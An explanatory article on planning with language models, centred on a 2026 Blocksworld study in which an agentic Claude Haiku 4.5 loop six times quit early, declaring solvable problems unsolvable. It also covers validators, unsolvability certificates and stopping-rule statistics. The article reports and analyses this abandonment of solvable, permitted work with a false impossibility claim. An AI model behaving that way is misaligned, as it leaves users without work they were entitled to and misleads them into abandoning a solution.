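# Direct and agentic planning with language models, and the mistaken judgement that a problem is unsolvable

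## Planning problems, validators and the decision to stop

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with finding a sequence of actions that leads from a given situation to a desired one. Researchers have worked on it since the 1960s, mostly with search programs known as classical planners. More recently, they have tried large language models on the same problems. A language model can write a whole plan and submit it to a checking program, or it can act in a loop, looking at the result of each action before choosing the next. Such a loop often lets the model end the run, so the model may wrongly conclude that a problem has no solution and stop. Models also make the opposite mistake and continue with tasks that are impossible to complete. How often each mistake occurs depends heavily on the model and the experimental setup.

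### What counts as a plan

A planning problem consists of an initial state, a set of actions and a goal. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, which are the changes it makes. Researchers usually write planning problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, so that programs can read them.

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) gives standard definitions of a valid plan and a solvable problem. In these definitions, γ(s, a) is the state that results from doing action a in state s, and it is defined only if the preconditions of a hold in s. A plan is a finite list of actions a₁, …, a_T. From the initial state s₀, each action produces the next state, s_t = γ(s_{t−1}, a_t). The plan is executable if every step is defined, and valid if it is executable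 and the last state s_T satisfies the goal. A problem is solvable if it has at least one valid plan.

Blocksworld is a standard test domain with blocks, a table and a single arm that holds at most one block. The arm has four actions. "Pick-up" lifts a block from the table, and "unstack" lifts a block off another block. Both require the arm to be empty and the lifted block to be clear, meaning that nothing is on top of it. "Put-down" places the held block on the table, and "stack" places it on another block, which must be clear.

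Take three blocks. C sits on A, while A and B stand on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Planning researchers call this problem the Sussman anomaly, after Gerald Sussman, who made it well known. Here is a six-action plan, with the check that each action needs:

| Step | Action | What must hold beforehand | Situation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | C is on A, C is clear, the arm is empty | The arm holds C; A is clear |
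| 2 | Put down C | The arm holds C | All three blocks stand on the table |
| 3 | Pick up B | B is on the table and clear, the arm is empty | The arm holds B |
| 4 | Stack B on C | The arm holds B, C is clear | B is on C |
| 5 | Pick up A | A is on the table and clear, the arm is empty | The arm holds A |
| 6 | Stack A on B | The arm holds A, B is clear | A is on B, B is on C |

Every precondition holds and the last state satisfies the goal, so the plan is valid and the problem is solvable. A plan that began with "pick up A" would fail at once, because C is still on top of A. A subtler mistake is to clear A, put C on the table and then stack A on B. All four actions are allowed and half of the goal holds, but B is stuck underneath A. Once C was on the table, four more actions would have finished the tower, but stacking A on B raises the number to six because A has to come off again. A state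 can therefore look closer to the goal while being further from it, which matters for any system that has to judge its own progress.

A validator is a program that carries out this line-by-line check. The best-known one is VAL (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004). Its developers first built it for an international planning competition, where it checked several thousand plans from the competing programs. When a plan is flawed, VAL can also suggest how to repair it. Experimenters choose whether to pass such information on to a language model, and often they do not.

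### Two procedures, and who ends them

*Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation* (Göbel, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) compares direct and agentic planning on Blocksworld problems, using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. Its versions of the two methods are clear enough to serve as the pattern for each.

Direct planning with retry works like this:

1. The model receives the rules of the domain and the problem in a single prompt.
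2. It writes a complete plan.
3. A validator checks the plan. If the plan is valid, the run ends in success.
4. If the plan is invalid, the experimenters' program throws it away, clears the conversation and prompts the model again from scratch. The model learns nothing about what went wrong.
5. Attempts continue until one passes or the time budget, here 180 seconds, runs out.

The attempts differ only because text generation is partly random, so Göbel and colleagues kept the randomness low but above zero.

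In the agentic loop, the model works inside a simulator:

1. The model receives the same rules and problem, along with descriptions of seven tools.
2. It chooses one action. The simulator applies the action if its preconditions hold, and returns the new state and a note of whether the goal is reached.
3. The model chooses its next call. It can act again, ask which actions are possible, look at the history of its moves, or reset everything to the initial state if the current line seems unproductive.
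4. It can submit a full sequence of actions for validation.
5. The run ends when the simulator confirms a valid plan, when the 180 seconds are over, or when the model stops.

In describing the method, Göbel and colleagues list only two stopping conditions, a confirmed plan and the time limit, and none of their seven tools is for declaring a problem impossible. In a few runs, the model nevertheless judged the problem unsolvable and stopped with time left. They call this an early exit, and it happened only in the agentic runs.

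A direct run ends when the validator accepts a plan or time runs out, whereas the model itself may end an agentic run. If the model wrote "this cannot be done" instead of a plan in a direct run, the validator would find no valid plan and the next attempt would start afresh. A passing misjudgement therefore wastes only one attempt in a direct run, but it can end an agentic run before the model has found a plan.

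This difference comes from the set-up, though, and direct planning has no built-in protection against giving up. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues let their direct planners answer "UNSOLVABLE" instead of giving a plan, and gave their step-by-step agents an explicit call for the same claim. An experimenter could also run an agentic loop that ignores the model's stop call and prompts it to continue. Acting step by step and being allowed to give up are separate design choices, so a comparison that changes both at once cannot show which one caused a difference in results.

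### Why "no plan exists" is harder to support

The steps of a plan are enough to show whether it works. Anyone who doubts the six steps above can go through them, and a program can do so in a fraction of a second. A correct plan passes this check whether it came from a lucky guess or a careful derivation.

The claim that no plan exists covers every possible sequence of actions, so finding fifteen invalid plans, or any finite number, does not prove it. An exhaustive search could prove it by visiting every reachable state and finding that none meets the goal, but the number of states grows very fast as problems get larger. With one arm, three blocks allow 22 states and ten blocks allow about 105 million.

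*The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) shows that deciding whether a planning problem has any plan is, in general, PSPACE-complete. This puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and nobody knows a fast method that works for every case. Recognising unsolvable problems is as hard as recognising solvable ones, because a procedure that always does one correctly also does the other. However, the evidence for an answer can be much longer when a problem is unsolvable. According to *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (Wang and Abdulaziz, 2025), a plan is usually short, while a proof that none exists can, in the worst case, be exponentially long in the size of the problem. Some solvable problems have only exponentially long plans, which are also slow to check.

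In classical planning, a certificate can prove that a problem is unsolvable. *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning* (Eriksson, Röger and Helmert, 2017) defines a certificate as a set of states that contains the initial state, contains no goal state, and has no action leading out of it. If such a set exists, no sequence of actions can reach a goal from the initial state. Conversely, every unsolvable problem has such a set, because the set of all reachable states meets these conditions.

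The three-block problem becomes unsolvable if the goal is changed to A on B, B on C and C on A. The 22 states form a certificate because they include the starting position, none contains this circular tower, and no action leads out of the set. The goal can also be ruled out without a list, because the last block placed would need to have another block on top of it while the arm was holding it. The arm lifts only clear blocks, and nothing can be put on a block it is holding.

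For large problems, a certificate has to describe its set of states compactly, so Eriksson and colleagues use logical formulas. They identified kinds of formula for which a program can check the three properties in time polynomial in the certificate's length. They also modified a planner to write certificates, built an independent checker, and found the overhead tolerable. *A Proof System for Unsolvable Planning Tasks* later made the format more flexible by replacing the single set with a list of checkable statements and rules for deriving unsolvability from them.

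Before these tools existed, the organisers of a 2016 competition for detecting unsolvable problems had to discourage guessing with a penalty. *Towards Certified Unsolvability in Classical Planning* (Röger, 2017) reports that they disqualified a planner from a whole domain if it called a solvable problem unsolvable. A language model that ends its run with "this problem is unsolvable" is normally making the same kind of unverified claim, but with no such penalty. The claim alone does not show whether the model has a sound argument, like the one about the circular tower, or just tried for a while and failed.

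Blocksworld is a special case that suits experiments because it is easy to check whether a problem is solvable. *On the complexity of blocks-world planning* (Gupta and Nau, 1992) showed that a Blocksworld problem is solvable exactly when the goal mentions only blocks that are present and describes an arrangement that could exist, with no block above itself and no two blocks directly on top of the same one. The proof gives a method for solving any such problem, which is to put every block on the table and then build the required towers from the bottom up. This takes at most two moves per block. Finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, but this method always finds a plan easily. An observer can therefore know that a claim of unsolvability is false even when no system in the experiment has produced a plan.

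### Right and wrong decisions to stop

A problem is solvable or it is not, and the model gives up on it or carries on. This makes four outcomes:

| | The model says "impossible" and stops | The model carries on |
|---|---|---|
| **Solvable problem** | False unsolvability claim | Justified persistence, which may or may not end in a valid plan |
| **Unsolvable problem** | Correct detection | Missed infeasibility |

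Some papers call a false unsolvability claim a "false abstention" or a "false negative", and some call a missed infeasibility a "false continue". Missing an infeasibility wastes the remaining budget, and may cause damage where actions have real consequences. A false unsolvability claim leaves a solvable problem unsolved, and a user who believes the claim may stop looking for a solution.

A model can make these errors for two reasons. It may discriminate poorly between solvable and unsolvable problems, or it may tell them apart fairly well but have a badly placed threshold, so that it labels problems "impossible" too often or too rarely. Separating these explanations requires two numbers: h, the share of unsolvable problems that the model labels "impossible", and f, the share of solvable problems that it labels "impossible".

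Changing the threshold for calling a problem impossible moves h and f in the same direction, whereas better discrimination widens the gap between them. In an invented example where h and f are both 60%, the word "impossible" carries no information. An instruction such as "give up only when you are certain" might lower both to 20%, which reduces false claims and correct detections alike and leaves the model still unable to discriminate. A model with h at 90% and f at 5% discriminates well, and the same instruction might lower those rates to 60% and 1%.

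In the experiments of Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, the models recognised unsolvable tasks in 32 of 360 runs and wrongly gave up on solvable ones in 1 of 1,440. They almost never said "impossible", but when they did they were nearly always right. This suggests a very high threshold for calling a task unsolvable. It is weaker evidence that the models were good at telling unsolvable tasks from solvable ones, since a large part of the correct detections came from a single, rather obvious task.

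How far to trust a model that stops also depends on the mix of problems it faces. If a share u of them is unsolvable, the proportion of "impossible" verdicts that are correct is

u·h / (u·h + (1 − u)·f).

With h at 50% and f at 5%, about 91% of "unsolvable" verdicts are correct when half of the problems are unsolvable. With the same h and f, the figure falls to about 34% when only one problem in twenty is unsolvable. If every problem is solvable, every such verdict is wrong. A benchmark with only solvable problems can therefore measure f but not h, and a model could get a perfect f of 0% on it by never judging a problem unsolvable.

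## The 2026 Blocksworld experiment that found the early exits

Göbel and colleagues, at the AIT Austrian Institute of Technology in Vienna, were interested in planning for robots. A robot has to put its actions in an order that reaches a goal, and a language model might do this without special programming for each new task. Coding agents had improved greatly by running their programs and reading the error messages, so the group tested whether a model would also plan better if it could try out its actions one at a time. Their results, published in March 2026, show at most a small benefit at a much higher cost. In six runs, the model stopped early because it judged the problem unsolvable.

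### The simulator and the test problems

The group wrote their own simulator, PyPDDLEngine, so that a model could carry out one action and look at the result. Existing classical planners and validators handle only finished plans. PyPDDLEngine connects to the model through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking language models to other programs. The model had tools for starting a session, querying the current state, listing the possible actions, carrying out an action, reviewing the history, validating a plan, and resetting.

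The test set consisted of 102 Blocksworld problems from the International Planning Competition, in their original order, which runs roughly from easy to hard. Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted each problem once by direct planning and once in the agentic loop, with 180 seconds for each run. The baseline was Fast Downward, a widely used classical planner, run under the same time limit in two configurations. The first stops as soon as it finds a plan, while the second keeps looking for shorter plans until time runs out. Plans from the first configuration averaged 14 actions on the ten easiest problems and 484 on the three it solved among problems 90 to 100.

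These problems are much larger than the three-block example. The standard set with a robot arm comes from the competition's 2000 edition. Log files from another planner show that problem 48 in this set has 23 blocks (*ipc 2000 blocks strips typed 48*) and problem 67 has 33 (*ipc 2000 blocks strips typed 67*). If Göbel and colleagues used the same numbering, as their description suggests, five of the six early exits happened on problems with more than 30 blocks.

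### A lead of three problems

Both Fast Downward configurations solved the same 87 problems, well ahead of either method that used the language model:

| Method | Valid plan | Out of time | Early exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Downward, either configuration | 87 (85.3%) | 15 | 0 |
| Direct planning with retry | 65 (63.7%) | 37 | 0 |
| Agentic loop | 68 (66.7%) | 28 | 6 |

The agentic loop solved three more problems than direct planning, but it used far more tokens, the words or pieces of words that language models read and write. An average direct run used 28,488 tokens and an average agentic run used 169,864. Per solved problem, direct planning used 44,705 tokens and the loop used 254,796, or 5.7 times as many. Over the whole test set, the loop used about 14.4 million more tokens than direct planning, or nearly five million for each extra solution.

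Even the lead of three may be luck. Each method had one run per problem, and the model's output is partly random, so a second round could easily have turned out differently. A fair test compares the two methods problem by problem and looks only at the problems that one solved and the other did not. Göbel and colleagues do not print this comparison, but their other counts are enough to work it out. All four methods solved 49 problems. Among the 15 that defeated Fast Downward, both model-based methods solved one, the loop alone solved three and direct planning alone solved one. Together with the totals, this gives:

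| | Loop solved it | Loop failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct planning solved it** | 50 | 15 |
| **Direct planning failed** | 18 | 19 |

So 33 problems separate the two methods, 18 in favour of the loop and 15 in favour of direct planning. If the methods were equally good, each of the 33 would be like the toss of a fair coin. The only splits more even than 18 to 15 are 17 to 16 and 16 to 17, so the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one is

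p = 1 − 2 · C(33, 16) / 2³³ ≈ 0.73,

where C(33, 16) is the number of ways to choose 16 problems out of 33. Two equally good methods would therefore produce a gap of this size or larger about three times in four. The data do not show that the methods are equal, either. A rough 95% interval for the loop's true advantage runs from 8 percentage points worse than direct planning to 14 points better.

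### The six early exits

The agent stopped early on problems 32, 88, 89, 96, 98 and 100. Direct planning, with the same model and time limit, found valid plans for 32, 88, 89 and 100, so the agent was wrong to call those four unsolvable. Fast Downward, a classical planner, also solved 32, 88 and 89 but ran out of time on 100.

Six exits in 102 runs is a rate of 5.9%, with a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 12%. If every problem in the set is solvable, this is an estimate of f, the rate of false unsolvability claims. The experiment does not show whether Haiku 4.5 would recognise an unsolvable problem.

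Most of the exits came late in the set, where the problems are hardest. That would fit a model that declares problems impossible because it has failed to solve them. Problem 32 fits less well, because both methods still solved many problems in that part of the set.

The early exits also explain much of an odd result among problems 80 to 90. The loop solved slightly more problems than direct planning overall, but in this group of ten it solved only two (20%), while direct planning solved five (50%). Göbel and colleagues point out that the neighbouring groups show no such reversal. The agent exited early on problems 88 and 89, both in this group, and direct planning solved both. If the agent had carried on and solved them, it would have trailed by one problem instead of three.

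Even without that correction, the reversal is weak evidence that the loop is really worse on problems of this size. The published counts imply that problem 86 was the only one in this group that both methods solved, so direct planning alone solved four and the loop alone solved one. Five flips of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly 37.5% of the time. A search through eleven groups of problems will also sometimes turn up a surprising result by chance.

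### Why the goals can be reached

Neither direct planning nor the loop solved problems 96 and 98, so a successful direct run cannot refute the agent's verdict on those two. A general argument about Blocksworld can. Gupta and Nau's method reaches any goal that describes a possible arrangement of the blocks. With a robot arm, it has two stages, and every action in them is allowed:

1. As long as any block stands on another, unstack the top block of a stack and put it on the table. The top block is clear, the arm is empty and the table has room for every block, so both actions are always allowed.
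2. Once every block is on the table, build the goal towers from the bottom up. To add a block, pick it up and stack it on the block that the goal places below it. The block to be moved is still clear, because its tower has not grown that far. The block below is clear too, because the goal puts only one block on top of it.

Each block has to move at most twice, and each move takes two arm actions, so a problem with 23 blocks can be solved in at most 92 actions and one with 33 blocks in at most 132.

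The same argument works from any point in a run. If the arm is holding a block, the agent can put it down and then begin with the first stage. Blocksworld therefore has no dead ends, meaning that an agent can still reach the goal whatever moves it has made. Nothing that happens during a run is a good reason to think the problem has become impossible.

Finding a plan is also fast. *Complexity Results for Blocks-World Planning* (Gupta and Nau, 1991) improves the method by leaving a block alone if it and everything below it are already in their final positions. The resulting plan is at most twice as long as the shortest one. *Linear time near-optimal planning in the blocks world* (Slaney and Thiebaux) describes programs that handle ten thousand blocks in a second. Fast Downward ran out of time on 15 problems because it is a general-purpose planner with no special method for Blocksworld, so its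 failures don't show that those problems are unsolvable.

Problems 96 and 98 are very unlikely to have self-contradictory goals, such as a circular tower. If they did, the agent could still have been right about them. The collection *Added IPC 2000 Blocks World example instances* contains four problem files from the 2000 competition, and the goal in each is a single tower that includes every block exactly once. Hoffmann, a planning researcher, wrote a program that generates problems in imitation of the competition's. It draws two complete random arrangements of the blocks and uses one as the start and the other as the goal. Such a goal cannot contradict itself, because it describes an arrangement that exists. The organisers may have made their problems differently, but the program's design shows how researchers normally build such a test set.

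Fast Downward solved 87 problems, and the model found plans for five of the 15 that Fast Downward missed, so at least 92 of the 102 problems are solvable. There is no reason to suspect that the rest are different. Göbel and colleagues also describe all six verdicts as incorrect. Four are provably false, and the other two almost certainly are.

### Short plans and the recall explanation

On the 49 problems that every method solved, the language model often wrote shorter plans than the Fast Downward configuration that looks for short ones. Both model-based methods averaged shorter plans than Fast Downward in four of the seven difficulty groups that contained such problems. Among problems 40 to 50, for instance, the model's plans averaged about 78 actions, compared with 93 for Fast Downward's.

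Göbel and colleagues suggest that the model was recalling solutions from its training data, since Blocksworld appears in many papers and web pages. They cite earlier experiments in which language models failed almost completely at Blocksworld after researchers renamed the actions. They also report that in their own experiment the model either wrote a nearly optimal plan or found none. They add that only an experiment with less familiar domains could confirm the explanation.

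Short plans alone are weak evidence that a model recalled particular solutions. Problem 48 in the 2000 set has 23 blocks, so even the crude version of the two-stage method needs at most 92 actions, and often fewer if correctly placed blocks are left alone. A model that had learned this general method could write plans of about the observed length for problems it had never seen. However, a model that understood why the method works would also recognize that every problem of this kind is solvable, and Haiku 4.5 called problems unsolvable six times.

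### What a handover would have gained

If a controlling program had treated each of the six early exits as another failed attempt and passed the problem to direct planning, four would have become successes, judging by direct planning's actual results. The total would have risen from 68 to 72 of 102, or 70.6%.

A handover to direct planning would have used relatively few tokens. Six average direct runs use about 171,000 tokens, roughly as many as one average agentic run, although hard problems probably use more than the average. It is less clear whether there would have been enough time. The direct runs had the full 180 seconds, whereas a handover would have had only the time the agent left, and Göbel and colleagues do not report when the exits happened. Direct planning made a median of two attempts on problems it solved and 15 on those it failed, or about 12 seconds per attempt on the failures.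 A minute of remaining time might therefore have been enough in many cases, though a plan for a large problem takes longer to write.

A score of 72 would still not show that the loop is the better method. A paired test against direct planning's score of 65 gives a p-value of about 0.26, and the four extra solutions would come from direct planning anyway. Early exits were also a smaller problem for the loop than timeouts. Of the 15 problems that only direct planning solved, the agent gave up on four and ran out of time on the other eleven. Running both methods in full on every problem would have solved 83, but it would have taken twice the time and used both methods' tokens.

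### Does a missing progress signal explain the result?

Göbel and colleagues attribute both the loop's small advantage and the early exits to the kind of feedback the agent received. When a coding agent runs a test that fails, the failure comes from outside the model and often points to the fault. In the planning simulator, a successful step shows only that the action was allowed, so the model has to judge for itself whether the action brought the goal closer. The group take the early exits as a concrete example of that judgement going wrong. They conclude that a robot's sensors should report progress towards the goal as well as the current state of the world.

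The explanation is plausible, but the agent could see more than it suggests. After every action, the simulator also returned the complete new state and whether the goal had been reached. In Blocksworld, this is enough to calculate a good measure of progress: the number of blocks in their final positions. A block is in its final position only if everything below it is too, and a program can check this quickly, as Gupta and Nau pointed out in their 1991 paper.

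In the three-block problem from the previous section, the goal is A on B and B on C. Once C is on the table, one block is in its final position. Stacking A on B then satisfies one of the goal's two conditions, but the count of correctly placed blocks stays at one because B is not yet on C. Stacking B on C raises the count to two. A model that counted this way would have avoided the trap. The agent had the information needed to work out this count but didn't have the count itself, which a small model may find hard to calculate for a state with more than 30 blocks.

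The model received even less feedback in direct planning than in the loop, yet only the loop had early exits. This is a larger problem for the missing signal as an explanation, because if poor feedback were enough to cause early exits, direct planning should have had them too. The missing signal may explain why the model misjudged a problem, but only the agentic procedure let that misjudgement end the run.

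The agent's memory may also have contributed to the early exits. Each direct attempt began with an empty conversation, whereas the agent could see its earlier unsuccessful moves and resets. A long record of failure might lead a model to conclude that no solution exists. The experiment cannot separate this effect from that of lacking a progress signal, because both conditions were present in the agent's loop.

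The time limit also helps explain the loop's modest score, since the agent ran out of time on 28 of the 34 problems it failed. The two-stage method needs at most 132 actions for 33 blocks, and a plan of that length leaves the agent less than a second and a half per action, even if it makes no mistakes. The agent could sometimes produce long plans in time. On problem 101, where direct planning and Fast Downward both failed, it produced a valid plan of 186 actions in under 140 seconds. Still, more time might have helped the loop as much as better feedback.

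To test their hypothesis, the group would need two versions of the loop that differ only in whether the simulator reports progress. They ran only the version without progress reports. As a next step, they propose comparing it with a version that adds an estimate of the distance to the goal after each action. Their contrast with coding agents is a poor substitute because the task and the models differ as well as the feedback.

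### Whether the set-up invited the model to stop

The published method includes no way to stop early, and Göbel and colleagues do not describe how the six runs ended. Most agent software ends a run when the model writes an ordinary reply instead of calling a tool, so the model may have written that the problem had no solution. Göbel and colleagues do not reproduce the final messages, so a reader cannot tell whether the model argued that the problem was impossible or only reported that it had found no plan.

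The wording of the prompt could greatly affect how often the model exits early. Asking the model to explain if it finds no solution would make early exits more likely, and telling it to keep trying until time runs out would make them rarer. Göbel and colleagues say they refined the prompts for both methods by studying records of the model's behaviour, but they do not print the prompts.

The released software does not settle the matter. Glama's *pypddlengine*, a page in a directory of MCP tools, lists and describes ten tools for the simulator. None is for declaring a problem unsolvable, and the descriptions don't mention that possibility. The reset tool's description even encourages persistence: "Use this to try a different approach." However, the listing does not include the experiment's prompts, and it covers a different version of the software. Unlike the paper's version, the listed one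 supports numerical quantities and has no tool for validating a whole plan.

The two methods may also have differed in temperature, a setting that makes the model's output more random as it increases. Göbel and colleagues set it to 0.2 for direct planning, but their agent software did not let them choose a value. If the agent ran at a higher temperature, that alone may have made it more likely to call a problem unsolvable by chance.

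All of these results come from one small model, Haiku 4.5, which the group chose to keep costs down, and they warn that a larger model might behave differently. They also warn that the six early exits might not recur if they ran the same problems again. Repeating the loop ten or twenty times on each of the six problems would show whether the model gives up on them reliably or only occasionally. If it does so only occasionally, restarting the agent after an early exit would often get past it.

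## How the option to stop changes the chance of success

An agent that gives up only occasionally can still miss many solutions, because each failed attempt gives it another chance to stop. A simple model for estimating this loss treats a run as a series of independent attempts at one solvable problem, each with the same probability p of success.

### Quitting after a failed attempt

Under direct planning with retry, a run of k attempts fails only if all k attempts fail. The chance of finding a valid plan is therefore

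1 − (1 − p)^k.

When p is 30%, at least one of two attempts succeeds 51% of the time, at least one of five 83% of the time, and at least one of fifteen 99.5% of the time. Researchers call the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds pass@k. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that pass@k is a fair measure of success only where a validator can pick out the correct attempt. The paper analyses 256 answers from a small Llama model to each of 500 competition mathematics problems. At least one answer was right on 88% of the problems, but the most common answer was right on only 45%.

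Now suppose that the model can also quit, and does so after a failed attempt with probability q. It reaches another attempt only if it fails and carries on, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − q). For a run with no time limit, the chances of succeeding on the first, second and every later attempt add up to

p + p(1 − p)(1 − q) + p(1 − p)²(1 − q)² + … = p / (p + q − pq).

With p at 30% and q at 10%, the chance of eventual success is about 81%. Each attempt has a 30% chance of ending the run in success and a 7% chance of ending it in a failure after which the model quits. The other 63% of the time, the run continues. Successes therefore make up 30 of every 37 endings, and allowing more time doesn't change that share. To match the 99.5% that fifteen attempts reach without quitting, this agent would have to succeed on 95% of its individual attempts.

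The loss is greatest on hard problems, where the model fails more often and so has more occasions to quit:

| Chance of success per attempt | 15 attempts, no quitting | 100 attempts, no quitting | Unlimited attempts, 10% chance of quitting after each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 97.6% |
| 30% | 99.5% | over 99.9% | 81.1% |
| 5% | 53.7% | 99.4% | 34.5% |
| 1% | 14.0% | 63.4% | 9.2% |

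Early exits cluster on the harder Blocksworld problems, which fits this pattern. It would also fit an agent that becomes more likely to quit as its failures accumulate, which a constant q does not capture. If quitting is random, a restart recovers most of the lost successes, since two runs of the 81% agent produce at least one success 96% of the time.

In the 30% example, quitting reduces the average number of attempts per problem from 3.3 to 2.7. But the agent also solves fewer problems, and the average number of attempts per solved problem stays at 3.3, because every attempt has the same 30% chance of success. Stopping can lower this average only if a failure gives some information about the next attempt.

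### Failures as evidence that no plan exists

Failures do carry information when some of the problems are impossible. Let u again be the share of unsolvable problems, and let p be the same for all the solvable ones. An unsolvable problem is certain to produce n failures in a row, while a solvable one does so with probability (1 − p)^n. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a problem is unsolvable after n failures is

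u / (u + (1 − u)(1 − p)^n).

Here is how it grows when one problem in ten is unsolvable and p is 30%:

| Failures so far | Probability that the problem is unsolvable | Chance that the next attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 27% |
| 5 | 40% | 18% |
| 10 | 80% | 6.1% |
| 11 | 85% | 4.5% |
| 15 | 96% | 1.2% |

So after ten failures, an agent in this position would be right to think the problem is probably unsolvable. But the result depends heavily on p. If each attempt at a solvable problem succeeds only 5% of the time, ten failures raise the probability that the problem is unsolvable from 10% to just 16%, and it takes 70 failures to reach 80%. An agent that overestimates its ability will therefore treat a short run of failures as much stronger evidence than it is.

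### When another attempt is worth its cost

Let a valid plan be worth V and let each attempt cost c, in money, time or tokens. Write P for the probability of unsolvability after the failures so far. The next attempt succeeds with probability p(1 − P), so it is worth making if

V · p · (1 − P) > c.

Each failure raises P and lowers the left-hand side. Once an attempt is not worth making, no later one will be, so the agent can stop without looking further ahead. If a plan is worth twenty times the resources an attempt uses, another attempt is worth making only if its chance of success is above 5%. In the example above, the agent should make eleven attempts and then stop.

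Announcing that the problem is impossible is a separate decision from stopping and has its own threshold. Suppose a false announcement does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good. The agent should then announce this only if P, the probability that the problem is impossible, is above 90%, which takes thirteen failures. After eleven or twelve failures, it has good reason to stop but should report only that it found no plan.

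Recent work on stopping rules mostly concerns the first of these decisions. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, treat generating answers with a language model as a version of Pandora's Box, an old problem in economics in which opening each box costs money. Their rule stops when another answer is unlikely to improve the result enough to justify the extra computation. It matched the quality achieved with a fixed number of answers while generating 15–35% fewer. *BEACON* (2025) takes a similar approach, updating its estimate of the value of another answer as the answers come in. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) studies when a model should abandon a line of reasoning. It distinguishes whether a problem has an answer from whether this model can find it, and its rule addresses only the second question.

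The distinction matters most when every problem is solvable, as in Blocksworld with consistent goals. With u at zero, the formula for P gives zero after any number of failures, so failures never justify the claim that no plan exists. If p is also known and fixed, they do not justify stopping to save money either, because the next attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. In practice, an agent does not know p, so failures can still be a good reason to stop.

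### Problems of unequal difficulty

No single value of p fits the direct runs of Göbel and colleagues, where the median was 2 attempts on solved problems and 15 on failed ones. A p of 30% would explain the median of 2, since about half of all problems would be solved within two attempts. But only one problem in 200 would still be unsolved after 15 attempts, and direct planning failed on 37 of 102. A p of 6.5% would match the share of failures after 15 attempts, but the median for solved problems would then be 6. Some problems were probably easy for the model, while it had almost no chance on others.

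Suppose an agent faces a mixture of solvable problems, where half have a 60% chance of success on each attempt and half have a 2% chance. The first attempt succeeds 31% of the time. After four failures, the problem is almost certainly one of the hard ones, and the next attempt has only a 3.6% chance of success. If a plan is worth twenty attempts to the agent, it should stop there, even though a plan exists. *The Retry Tax* (2026) describes the same effect on cost when a service retries a mixture of easy and hard tasks. Later successes cost more than early ones because the easy tasks have already dropped out.

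An agent with other problems to work on can leave a hard one for later. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, propose trying every problem once, removing those solved and repeating this with the rest. They prove that, when nobody knows in advance which problems are hard, no other way of distributing independent attempts solves more problems on average for the same total budget. On a set of real software faults, the method needed 17 to 36 times fewer attempts than working on each problem until it was solved, though that baseline is weak because a single very hard problem can use up the whole budget. The method still saves attempts, as giving up early does, but the agent never has to judge a problem impossible.

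Success also grows more slowly with repeated attempts when problems differ in difficulty. For a mixture of problems with average success rate p, Bay and Yearick prove that 1 − (1 − p)^k is only an upper limit on the chance of success within k attempts. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, examined repeated attempts by the Pythia family of models at 128 mathematics problems. On each problem, the chance that every attempt would fail fell exponentially, as the formula predicts. Averaged over all the problems, it fell much more slowly, as a power of the number of attempts, because a few problems with tiny success rates remained unsolved even after very many attempts. Meir and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.34 for a small Llama model on programming problems. At that rate, halving the share of unsolved problems takes nearly eight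 times as many attempts.

More attempts can nevertheless greatly increase the chance of success. In the data that Bay and Yearick reanalysed, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was right on 27% of single attempts at competition mathematics problems, but solved 98% of the problems at least once in 10,000 attempts. Many of those problems would have looked hopeless after ten or twenty failures.

A harder benchmark gave a less encouraging result. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports 32 runs of GPT-5 on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems whose answers the organisers know. One run solved 29% of the problems, and all 32 together solved 46%. If every problem had had the same 29% chance of being solved on each run, 32 runs would have solved nearly all of them. Doubling the number of runs from 16 to 32 added only 1.5 percentage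 points. Epoch AI then randomly chose ten problems that neither GPT-5 nor any other model had solved and gave GPT-5 another hundred tries at each, but it solved none of them.

Those 132 failures per problem are good evidence that more attempts by GPT-5 wouldn't be worthwhile, but they aren't evidence that the problems have no answer, or proof that p is zero. A success rate of 2% would produce 132 failures in a row about 7% of the time, and a rate of one in a thousand would do so nearly 90% of the time. In an example from Epoch AI, a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. The model would need 709 attempts to have an even chance of solving that problem.

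Forecasting from small samples can help, but only with further assumptions. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) develops a method for predicting success over many attempts from a limited number. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that a test with n attempts per problem cannot fully determine the success rate for more than n attempts, however many problems it contains. Different mixtures of difficult and impossible problems can produce exactly the same results up to n attempts.

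### Attempts within one conversation

The formulas also assume that one attempt does not affect the next. This is reasonable for direct planning, because Bay and Yearick found that a model's success rate on a given problem hardly changed between separate sessions with the same settings. But an agent still has access to its earlier attempts, which may help it improve or lead it to repeat its mistakes.

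Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, models the harmful case. The first attempt succeeds with probability p₀ and every later one with a lower probability p₁, so the chance of success within k attempts is

p₀ + (1 − p₀)[1 − (1 − p₁)^(k−1)].

Yang applies this to a coding agent that solved 76.1% of its tasks at the first attempt and 81.2% within three. Independent attempts with equal p would have reached 98.6%. The formula gives 81.2% if p₁ is 11.3%, but this is a weak test because Yang chose p₁ to fit that figure. Differences in difficulty between tasks could produce the same gap. Yang's comparison also includes a coding agent that started afresh each time, and it solved 49.5% in five attempts, where independent attempts with equal p would have reached 86.7%.

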